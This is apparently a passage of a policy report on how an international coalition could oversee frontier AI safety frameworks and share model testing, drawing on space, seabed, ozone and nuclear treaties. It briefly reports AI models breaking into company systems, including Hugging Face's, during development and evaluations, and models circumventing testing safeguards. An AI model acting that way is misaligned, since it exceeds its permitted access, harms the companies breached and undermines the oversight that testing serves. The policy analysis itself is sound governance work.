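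Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025 to allow it to release a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge from its first framework, published in 2023, to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. According to Semafor, an executive justified the decision by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company now argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

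Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delaying development and deployment in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic will wait until it matches them. "Highly capable" currently means able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. An outsider could hardly tell whether either condition held, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information itself.

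Anthropic's other commitments do not depend on what its rivals do. It will keep its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether the company followed its procedures.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, thought the change was smaller than it looked. A footnote in earlier versions had let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if competitors did not have equivalent ones. Anthropic also did not remove any safeguard already in place, though it turned some future security standards, such as protection against theft of model weights by hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund still thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and feared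 that other companies would copy the change without also adopting the new reports.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by July a review panel convened by the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. The institute campaigns for strict controls on AI, and the panel includes several researchers who share its concerns, so the panel's grades are open to dispute. The changes to the pause commitments are easier to confirm because the companies publish their frameworks.

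Companies have also moved the other way. OpenAI began to rewrite its framework in August 2026 after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. It was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

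These documents change too often for a coalition to treat one version as a fixed promise. Anthropic published three more versions of its policy between the February rewrite and the end of May.

### Reporting, supervision and liability

A state can answer for its companies in three ways.

- **Reporting.** The state tells other members which of its companies have frameworks, what the frameworks contain and how they have changed. It breaks its obligation only by failing to report or by reporting falsely.
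- **Supervision.** The state must make a serious effort to ensure that its companies keep adequate frameworks and follow them. It breaks its obligation if its own effort is inadequate, even if nothing goes wrong.
- **Liability.** The state must make good the harm when one of its companies breaks its commitments, however hard the government tried to prevent it.

International law does not normally treat a company's conduct as the state's. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility from the UN's International Law Commission, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own officials, bodies that exercise governmental authority, and private parties that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is also responsible for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct the state's. Still, the commitments of a signatory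 such as the Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to an Abu Dhabi government research council, come closer to being a government's own than Anthropic's do.

A state can still break international law by failing to make a reasonable effort to control private parties. This duty is called due diligence. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that the initial attack was not Iran's own act, but that Iran had violated its duty to protect the embassy. Once Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation, it became an act of the state. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the court said that due diligence requires a state to enforce its rules on private operators as well as adopt them.

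Due diligence corresponds to the supervision grade. But no general rule of international law obliges a state to make companies follow their own safety frameworks, so a coalition would have to create that obligation by agreement. Governments have made comparable agreements about outer space and the deep seabed.

#### Outer space

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision" from a government. Lawyers disagree about whether this makes every act of a private operator an act of the state, but at a minimum, a government cannot avoid responsibility on the grounds that a company owned the satellite.

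The case of the American broadcaster Dish Network shows how such supervision works for a promise that a company wrote itself. Dish had told the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that it would retire a satellite to an orbit about 300 km above its working orbit. The satellite ran short of fuel and stopped at about 122 km above. In 2023 Dish admitted liability and paid a $150,000 penalty. The FCC could act because it had made Dish's plan a condition of the company's licence. A frontier developer's framework could become a binding condition in the same way.

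States' duties in space go beyond supervision. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. The satellite belonged to the Soviet state, so the case is weak evidence of how readily a government would pay for a private company's mistake.

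States accepted these duties when there was hardly any private space industry. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, and Article VI was a compromise that let companies operate there under government supervision. An AI coalition would ask governments to answer for some of the most valuable companies in the world, which would lobby against the obligation.

#### The deep seabed

Mining the international seabed is a closer model for a coalition, because a company needs a state sponsor to get a contract. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 people, wanted to sponsor a company but worried that it could not afford the damages if something went wrong. Its questions led to a 2011 advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

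The Chamber held that a sponsor must do its utmost to make the company comply but does not guarantee that it will. The sponsor needs laws, regulations and administrative measures, and a contract with the company cannot replace them. The required effort rises with the risk of the activity and with new knowledge. Under the same standard, an AI regulator could start by reading a company's own test results, but would fall short if it did nothing more once better methods became available.

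The sponsoring state pays damages only if it failed in its duty and that failure caused the harm. If the state was diligent and the company cannot pay, the victims may get nothing, so the Chamber suggested that a trust fund could compensate them. The Chamber also refused to give developing states a lower standard of diligence, because companies would then set up in the states with the weakest rules, as shipowners do with flags of convenience.

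### Laws that turn frameworks into duties

An AI coalition could build on existing approaches to supervision. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds that all of them call for developers to adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. They differ mainly in which companies they cover and whether they require outside checks.

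In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. A company that signs the code must write a safety framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office, and record how and why the framework changes. A company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

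California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. False statements about compliance are illegal, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same scope, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations by companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Both laws let developers decide whether to use outside evaluators. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside evaluation. The EU's code also requires it, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

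The EU covers many more models than California does, because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can designate smaller models. CSIS counted only three models above California's threshold in public estimates from May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Anthropic had no model in that count, but Williams and Freund note that it has published a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties. Developers know how much computing power they used and outsiders have to estimate it, so a state that reports on "its frontier companies" will need the authority to ask them for the figures.

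California's attorney general also sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside evaluators deep access to its models and systems, partly to meet its promises under the White House accord of September 2026. Still, California is doing more to hold the company to account than a coalition could expect from most national governments.

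A coalition would nevertheless have to deal with Washington. International law treats the acts of a country's regions as acts of the country, and a government cannot excuse a breach by pointing to its constitution. But a federal government can't always make a region comply. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States must review the convictions of Mexican prisoners whom it had not told of their right to contact their consulate. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that Texas did not have to obey, and Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín. If the United States relied on SB 53 to qualify for a coalition, it would be answerable for enforcement by California's attorney general, whom the federal government cannot instruct.

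The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so France cannot supervise Mistral's framework under the act. Unless the EU itself joined the coalition, France would owe a duty that only the Commission could perform.

### A company weakens its framework after admission

Merrow, the hypothetical state with one frontier developer and a small testing institute, joins a coalition in January. In its safety framework, the developer has promised not to release any model that can take over a well-defended company network unless safeguards block that use. In June the company revises the framework to allow the release of such a model without those safeguards if a rival has already released one as capable.

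Merrow's obligations depend on what the coalition asked of it and on what happens next. Every framework must meet the coalition's minimum standard.

| What happens | Reporting | Supervision | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new framework still meets the minimum | Merrow notifies members of the change | The regulator reviews the change and records why it is acceptable | Merrow owes nothing |
| The new framework falls below the minimum, the regulator does nothing, and no harm follows | Merrow complies if it notifies members | Merrow is in breach | There is no damage to pay for |
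| The regulator orders the company to restore the safeguard, the company secretly disobeys, and criminals use the model to do $300 million of damage | Merrow reports the incident | Merrow complies if its checks were reasonable | Merrow owes $300 million |

Reporting takes little effort, and any state could do it. The coalition could borrow California's 30-day limit and ask Merrow to send members the old and new texts, the company's reasons and Merrow's own assessment. But a state could report truthfully every month while its developer abandoned one safeguard after another. Reporting would be enough only if members acted on the information, for example by testing the developer's next model themselves before allowing its use.

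Supervision would require more than Merrow's institute can do. The regulator would need the power to demand an explanation before the change takes effect and to delay a release. Somebody would also have to judge whether the company's claim about its rival was true. Merrow could hire another member's institute to do that analysis, but would have to make the decision itself.

Making states liable only for breaches would not cover this case, because the company rewrote its framework rather than breaking it. A state would pay if its developer left a strong promise in place and failed to honour it, but would owe nothing if the developer deleted the promise the day before the release. Merrow's government would therefore have a reason to welcome the change.

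A coalition minimum for company frameworks seems better than holding each company to the version in force on the day of admission. Companies could rewrite anything above the minimum, and the state would have to act if they went below it. Holding companies to the admission-day version would prevent backsliding, but it would also keep thresholds and tests that soon go out of date, and a company planning to slow down later would have good reason to weaken its framework before its state applied. The common elements of existing frameworks would be a reasonable start for the minimum. In August 2024 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that each policy it studied included thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests to see whether models were approaching them, and stronger security and deployment safeguards for models that did.

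If the United States had belonged to a coalition with these rules, Anthropic's rewrite of its policy would probably not have put the country in breach. Anthropic kept its existing protections and published the new policy with its reasons, so a regulator could reasonably have accepted the change. It would have been a breach only if the minimum included a duty to pause. Several companies have abandoned that duty, and governments would find it the hardest requirement to agree on.

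If Merrow fell short, members could suspend recognition of its test results for that company's models until the regulator had dealt with the problem. Merrow would have a reason to act, because its developer would face separate tests in every member state.

### Would binding commitments make frameworks worse?

Companies put ambitious promises in voluntary documents partly because nobody can sue them for falling short. If a state were held responsible for every promise its companies made, it would press them to promise less, and the companies' lawyers would advise the same.

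Anthropic keeps its legal obligations in a separate document from its own policy, which lets it promise more in the policy without legal risk. Its experience with the old pledge shows that strict triggers can distort testing. Williams and Freund write that reaching a higher threshold would have meant very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached it. A state liable for its companies' breaches would have the same reason to accept a doubtful test result.

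Binding a state only to the minimum avoids much of this, since companies could promise more without creating new obligations for their government. Many companies would then do no more than the minimum. CSIS describes the most widely accepted measures as the least that everyone could agree on, and a coalition's minimum would probably be similar. The coalition could raise the minimum as the methods improve, but only if members had agreed on how to do so before joining.

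The objection also assumes that companies set their ambitions in isolation. Anthropic said it dropped its pledge because its rivals had not made the same one. It still promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, and a coalition that checked every developer could provide that evidence. OpenAI has made a similar argument. In November it called for common capability thresholds and proof of safeguards before a developer crosses each one, so that cautious companies do not lose out commercially, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026).

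A binding condition might therefore make companies more ambitious, but only if it covered nearly all of them. One uncovered developer with a comparable model would be enough to release Anthropic from that promise. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which are based in the United States, China and Europe, so a coalition of like-minded allies would not cover them all.

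### Companies with several homes

A developer might have its headquarters in California, train a model in a data centre in the Gulf and sell it to customers everywhere. Seoul's definition assigns the developer one home government, which is simple but puts nearly all the responsibility on a few states and gives companies a reason to move.

Space law has had to deal with the same problem. In 2018 the American start-up Swarm put four tiny satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused permission, fearing they were too small to track. The FCC later made Swarm pay $900,000, which it could do because the company was American, wherever the rocket took off. India, as a launching state, could also have had to pay for any damage, so neither government could avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

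If a company has the nationality of one state but investors from another control it, the seabed rules also require both states to sponsor it. An AI coalition could divide the work by what each government can control. The headquarters state would supervise the framework, the state with the data centre would report large training runs, and every state where the company sells the model could bar it.

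More than one regulator would then have a say over the same framework, as already happens when an American developer sells in the EU. Companies would have less to gain from moving, but they could also face duplicate audits and conflicting orders. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes yearly independent audits of large developers under common standards, so that one audit could serve several jurisdictions. This would save OpenAI money, but it would also save governments money, and members could insist on choosing or approving the auditor.

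A company could still move to a small member state that supervised it properly but could never pay for a disaster. Nauru had the same worry about seabed mining. Strict liability would deter such a state from hosting developers, or lead it to promise compensation it could not pay. A fund like the one the Chamber suggested would help victims more than strict liability, and developers could pay into it according to how capable their models were.

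## States without frontier developers or testing capacity

Most states that might join an AI coalition have no frontier developer, so a duty to test domestic models before release would not affect them. If the coalition instead required every member to run a testing institute, most could not staff one. In treaties on the ozone layer and nuclear material, governments dealt with similar differences by giving some members lighter duties.

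### The shortage of testers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, estimates that probably only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Most are at a handful of non-profits and government institutes. METR has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, another non-profit, has 15 to 20. If 100 states each hired 20 such specialists, they would need 2,000.

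Britain's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to national computing resources. DSIT, the British technology ministry, plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, a small cut. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) puts base pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000 at the EU's AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at the British institute. If the EU has trouble matching British pay, Kenya will have more, and could lose the testers it trains.

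The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, finds that government-backed AI institutes have spread to more countries, but that a small number of countries still have most of the advanced model development and large-scale computing power. Many of the new institutes will therefore have no local developer of advanced models to test.

More money and chips would not be enough. Adan and colleagues examined twelve projects that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions between 2022 and 2025. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, needed only about 20 hours on high-end chips for its speech recognition study, covered by a foundation grant. A Spanish-led study of ultrasound scans ran on a single consumer graphics card, but the hospitals in five African countries only collected the images because they lacked the expertise and authority, rather than the hardware, to run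 the evaluation. All twelve projects also relied on temporary resources, such as grants or free cloud credits, which makes it hard to keep testing as companies release new models.

### An index of 24 countries

The broadest evidence on government capacity is an index published in November 2026 by the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the programme behind it. Contributors included Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, the British Standards Institution and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments.

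The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from public documents, using laws and institutions in place on 31 August 2026. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier from S (the highest) to D on each indicator. They treated tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". A "no" means only that they found no evidence, so governments with poor websites can score lower.

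Countries did best on institutions and organisation, where 51% of the ratings were S or A. The share was 34% for technical safety and evaluation, and 27% for accountability, which includes rules for AI agents and open models. High-income countries scored much higher than the rest, but the poorest group contained only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, so the index offers little evidence about low-income states. Kenya was not in the sample.

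The indicator closest to a testing condition covers red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), evaluation of whole systems and safety checks before deployment. Fewer than 40% of countries received a grade of S or A. A country can get an A if "domestic institutions" have published red-team results and an evaluation of a whole system or agent. Company documents count, so a state with no testing law or institute could get an A if a local developer published both. A state that had passed a testing law but done nothing else would get a C.

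That is reasonable for an index of national readiness, which is meant to include companies. It would be a poor basis for admitting a state to a coalition, because the coalition needs to know what the government can do. The coalition could still use the answers to individual questions, such as whether a regulator has suspended or restricted an AI system since 2024.

### Article 5 and the Multilateral Fund

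The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 5 let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years only if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person per year. For CFCs, then common in refrigerators and aerosols, countries that qualified had to freeze consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010. Rich countries had to end theirs by 1996.

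Governments added the Multilateral Fund to the Montreal Protocol in 1990. Rich members pay into it according to the United Nations scale of contributions, and its committee has approved more than $4 billion of spending. The fund covers "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of complying. A refrigerator factory could claim for the equipment it needed to change chemicals, but not for its ordinary running costs. The fund also helps pay for small ozone offices in over 140 governments.

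If the money or technology does not arrive, a developing country can notify the treaty's secretariat that it has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply. The other members cannot start proceedings against it until they have met to decide what to do. An AI coalition should copy this rule, because otherwise rich members could require a poorer state to have an institute, fail to fund it, and then punish the state for not having one.

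The ten-year delay is a worse fit for AI. Ozone loss built up over decades, so a country with low consumption did limited damage during its extra years. A single frontier model could cause severe harm soon after release, wherever its developer was based. A coalition could give a state ten years to build an institute, but it should still require testing of any frontier models trained there in the meantime.

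Article 5 status also caused a problem because the consumption limit determined who qualified only until 1999, and countries that held the status afterwards generally kept it however rich they became. The United Arab Emirates, Singapore and South Korea still have it, although the World Internet Conference, using World Bank categories, classes all three as high-income. Under a 2016 amendment, the Emirates does not have to freeze its use of HFCs, a newer family of refrigerants, until 2028, while most rich countries had to start cutting theirs in 2019. An AI coalition should base lighter duties on what a state currently hosts, and check this every year.

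### The small quantities protocol

Most members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors verify the declaration. Since the 1970s a state with very little material has been able to sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of these procedures. The limits include ten tonnes of natural uranium and about one kilogram of plutonium, and the state must have no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor.

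Under the original text, a qualifying state did not have to send the agency an opening inventory or accept routine inspections. It did not have to give details of a new facility until six months before nuclear material arrived there. The agency therefore had no good way to find out whether a state still qualified.

In September 2005 the IAEA's governing board decided that this was a weakness in its system and changed the standard text. A state with a small quantities protocol now has to submit an opening inventory, accept inspections and notify the agency as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. A state with an existing or planned facility no longer qualifies. But the board could not impose the new text on states that had signed the old one, and about thirty still had it in 2020. The board approved Saudi Arabia's protocol in June 2005, three months before the change. Saudi Arabia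 kept the old terms while it built a research reactor, and gave them up only at the end of 2024.

A coalition can avoid that delay if every member accepts in advance that the terms may change. It should also require even the least active members to declare whether they have frontier developers or large data centres, and give other members the right to check.

### Duties by role

A coalition could assign duties according to three roles, and a state with more than one role would have the duties of each.

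| Role | What triggers the duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Uses frontier models | Joining the coalition | Declare developers and large data centres; report serious incidents; have the legal power to suspend a model |
| Hosts large data centres | A decision to build a site with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips | Register the chips; identify customers; report large training runs; admit inspectors |
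| Houses a developer | A company's notice that it plans a training run above the compute threshold, or that it is moving its headquarters to the state | Ensure an independent test before release; supervise the company's safety framework; have the legal power to delay a release |

The 10,000-chip limit would give a coalition time to react. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 of them would need about 290 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, while 100,000 would need about 29 days and 1,000 almost eight years. A site below the limit is therefore unlikely to produce a frontier model unnoticed unless its owner links it to other sites. To cover that case, the declaration should count all of an operator's sites together.

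### Kenya, the United Arab Emirates and France

Kenya would join as a state that uses models. Its institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, according to Adan and colleagues, no publicly documented dedicated computing power. Under these rules, Kenya would not have to test a new American model for biological risks. It would need a law allowing a regulator to suspend a model, and someone to receive incident reports and read other members' test results. It could also contribute work that others do badly, such as testing in Kiswahili and designing test tasks on fraud from local cases.

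Kenya's role could change quickly. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a geothermal-powered data centre there, with 100 megawatts in its first phase. If built and filled with AI chips, that phase could power roughly 70,000 H100s, seven times the limit in the table. Kenya would have to register the chips and report large training runs from the day the decision to build became final. A small regulator could learn the necessary record-keeping and inspection skills much faster than it could learn to test for biological risks.

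In 2025 G42, OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi. The United Arab Emirates would have to report training runs there, even if an American company carried them out and the United States supervised the company's safety framework. The Emirati foreign minister signed the September call that the President of Finland published. The call also asks governments to ensure that countries in all regions have access to "trusted evaluation". The Emirates can afford their own institute, so they should not qualify for money from a fund, whatever their status under the ozone treaty.

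France has capable testers and a leading developer, Mistral. France's institute supplied a cyber security benchmark to the Network's exercise in February 2025. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Mistral the lowest score of nine companies, with an F in five of the six categories, including risk assessment and safety frameworks. The index relies partly on what companies publish, so it may underrate a company that tests privately. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for Mistral's models, so France would also need the Commission's findings before it could assure a coalition that Mistral tests them.

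The compute threshold also decides whether France and the Emirates count as developer states. The public estimates that CSIS used in May 2026 included no French or Emirati model above 10^26 operations. Under a 10^26 threshold, France would have no testing duty for Mistral, and a company with weak safety practices would escape testing because its models were too small. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would probably include Mistral. To cover developers like Mistral, a coalition would need the lower threshold or the power to designate particular models, as the European Commission can.

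### When a developer moves

Lighter testing duties for some states could attract the companies that most want to avoid testing. A developer could move its headquarters from a state with a strict regulator to one that had joined the coalition as a user of models. The ozone treaty had a similar problem with goods. After rich countries stopped making CFCs, smugglers brought them in from countries where production was still legal, and in 1997 members agreed to require import and export licences.

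When a developer moves, its new home state's duties should rise automatically. Suppose the developer in Merrow, the hypothetical state with a small testing institute, moves to a neighbour with no testers. Under the table's rules, the neighbour would become a developer state when the company announced the move, without any vote or renegotiation. The neighbour would have to ensure an independent test before the company's next release.

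But the neighbour might need two years to build an institute, and the company could train a new model on 100,000 chips in a month. An automatic duty alone would put the neighbour in breach almost at once, punishing it without making the model any safer. The coalition could require Merrow's institute to keep testing the company's models for two years after the move, at the company's expense. During that time, members would bar untested models from their markets. The company would then gain very little by leaving, and the neighbour would have time to hire staff.

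Two weaknesses would remain. A company could move to a state outside the coalition, where only the market ban would apply to it. It could also keep its training runs just below the compute threshold, and better algorithms would make the resulting models more capable every year. The coalition would have to lower the threshold regularly or let assessors designate models based on their capabilities. Governments would probably resist the second option, because it makes their duties harder to predict.

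### Ways to supply testing capacity

A state without testers can get test results most quickly by accepting another member's through mutual recognition. It would need only a few people who could read the reports and ask questions. But it would depend on the developer's home government allowing the tests, and the tests might miss problems that matter locally. In the Network's language exercise of February 2025, the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points. Kenya could not safely assume that a model that did well in English would do well in Kiswahili. Richer countries face language problems too. The automated grader in that exercise disagreed with human reviewers most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of answers.

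Regional institutes would let several governments share the cost. The eight members of the East African Community, including Kenya, already have a joint aviation safety agency that harmonises their rules. If they split the British institute's planned budget of £60 million equally, each would pay £7.5 million a year. That is still a lot to spend on an institute with no local frontier developer, and the members would have to agree on its location and how to divide the cost. The institute would also compete for the same few hundred specialists. A smaller body that tested models in regional languages and checked other members' reports would be much easier to staff.

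Members with strong institutes could also lend evaluators. This would suit a state that suddenly acquired a developer, because the visitors could work under the state's legal powers while training local staff. Lending five people for six months would take up to 5% of the British institute's technical staff, so it could help only a few states at once. The host should choose evaluators from a country other than the developer's home, since a government may go easy on its own companies. Developers might not want foreign officials to see their models.

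Some forms of help need very few people. Britain's institute has published Inspect, its software for running tests, for anyone to use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of current AI governance, concludes that this lets countries share evaluation capacity even where they do not share authority. Governments can also add testing to an existing body, as Singapore did, instead of creating a new one. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*, this can be more bureaucratic and use more resources, but need not mean a slow start.

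Mutual recognition is the only realistic choice for most states when they join. Shared testing, in which each institute runs part of an evaluation, would then give them practice. Borrowing evaluators makes most sense in an emergency, and setting up a regional institute several years after joining.

### Second-class members

The strongest argument against lighter duties is that states which do less testing will also have less say in what testers look for. Adan and colleagues found some evidence of this in the Network's exercises, where Singapore used its own instruments to score Kenya's fraud tasks. Across the twelve African projects, teams that controlled an evaluation's design but not its resources were partially independent at most. Adan and colleagues argue that more resources on the same terms would not close this gap.

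Income does not fully explain the division of labour, since Canada had much the same role as Kenya. Some division is also sensible when one institute has a hundred testers and another has a handful. It becomes a problem if it is permanent, or if the state doing the smaller share cannot object to how others interpret its results.

Adan and colleagues suggest conditions that a coalition could write into its rules. Participants would get written, multi-year terms of access to models, and could publish separately and keep using the tests they helped build. Graders would have to be reliable in each language. The 2026 papers on the exercises list Kenyan staff as co-authors, but the records show no right to rerun the tests or reuse the material.

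The coalition would also have to decide who votes on standards. The Multilateral Fund's committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither group can impose its terms. Under a similar rule, states that only use models could block standards that ignored fraud or local languages, and states with developers could block tests they thought unworkable.

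Developer states would bear most of the costs and would have to protect test material that could help people build weapons, so they might still refuse to give that much power to governments with nothing to test. But they could restrict that material to a small group while sharing control of the agenda. Governments that only use models also have a stake, since their hospitals, banks and citizens are exposed to the same systems.

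A government with nobody who understands test reports would gain little from an equal vote. Before a coalition pays for any new institute, it should pay for two or three people with this expertise in every member state that lacks it, much as the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund supports national ozone offices.

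## The Paris summit of 2025 and the return to testing in 2026

Members of a coalition can share the work of testing only if they agree on what to test for. Governments first put such an agreement in writing in November 2023, at a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, "even catastrophic", harm, through deliberate misuse or because people fail to control them. They were especially concerned about cyber security and biotechnology. They declared that developers had a strong responsibility to make these models safe, including by testing them, but set no standard, deadline or penalty.

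The next day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and several leading developers agreed that governments should have a role in testing frontier models before and after deployment. China was not part of this group. The same ten countries and the EU issued the May 2024 Seoul statement that led to the Network. From the start, far more governments agreed on the risks than agreed that governments should test for them.

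### From safety to action

Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. France co-chaired the next full summit with India in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. Trust in AI was one of its five themes, alongside public-interest AI, work, innovation and global governance. President Macron used the occasion to announce about €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. Global Relay's *From AI safety to AI action* described a move from worrying about regulation to investing in innovation.

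In Seoul, ministers had agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks before the Paris summit. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains no thresholds and no testing duty. Most of it concerns access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. In the only paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories credit Bletchley and Seoul with advancing cooperation and note the companies' voluntary commitments. They also undertake to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information and to continue working on transparency, but these commitments have little to do with biological weapons or loss of control.

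The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports that 58 countries, including China, signed on the day. VOV World (2025), citing the French presidency, later put the number at 61.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Washington gave no immediate explanation, according to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters, but DW (2025) reported that Vice President Vance warned during his visit that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation. A British spokesperson said that Britain joined only initiatives in its national interest. ThePrint, citing other media, added that London thought the statement did not go far enough on global governance or national security. A clause on testing for severe risks would have met part of the British objection and probably strengthened the American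 one. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and its staff continued testing models for cyber and biological risks.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted governments to act with more urgency. Yoshua Bengio, who had chaired the report on AI risks that governments commissioned at Bletchley, made a similar complaint. But the French approach had a reasonable basis, because most of the countries represented in Paris had no frontier developer and would have had little to do at a summit devoted to severe risks.

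India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and kept to the broader agenda. Its declaration supports secure and trustworthy AI in general terms, relies on voluntary measures and sets no duty to test for severe risks. Companies at the summit separately promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve evaluations in more languages, which would help Kenya more than anything in the Paris statement. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations signed the declaration, this time including both the United States and China.

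### The Call for Control

By September 2026 governments had more concrete reasons to return to testing, including the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's July disclosure that Claude had breached three companies' systems during evaluations. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, then initiated the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*.

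The official list published by Finland's president has 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which probably explains why Stanciuc counted 21 countries.

The demand for mandatory testing is weaker than it looks. The leaders asked companies to include it in their own safety protocols, so a company could comply by requiring its staff to run tests, without any law. The leaders also asked companies to give "qualified evaluators" enough access to assess risks, but did not say who would decide which evaluators qualify.

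The signatories also asked UN member states to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution could serve as the judge that an entry term needs. But the thresholds do not exist yet, and the signatories asked states only to explore the idea.

The Call also does not specify what companies should test for. Its opening mentions AI systems that circumvent testing safeguards, exploit vulnerabilities and get into real-world systems without permission, which are cyber and control risks. It does not mention chemical or biological weapons, although several signatory governments already evaluate models for them. A short text is easier to sign, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he wanted to build common ground and "bring more countries along".

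### Nine governments and nine companies

Macron returned to severe risks on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, when he brought together about 50 people, many of them by video. France published the resulting text as the Paris Call, and the Netherlands as the Paris Declaration. Its signatories name the earlier work they are building on, including the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting at Evian and the September Call, but do not mention Macron's own 2025 summit.

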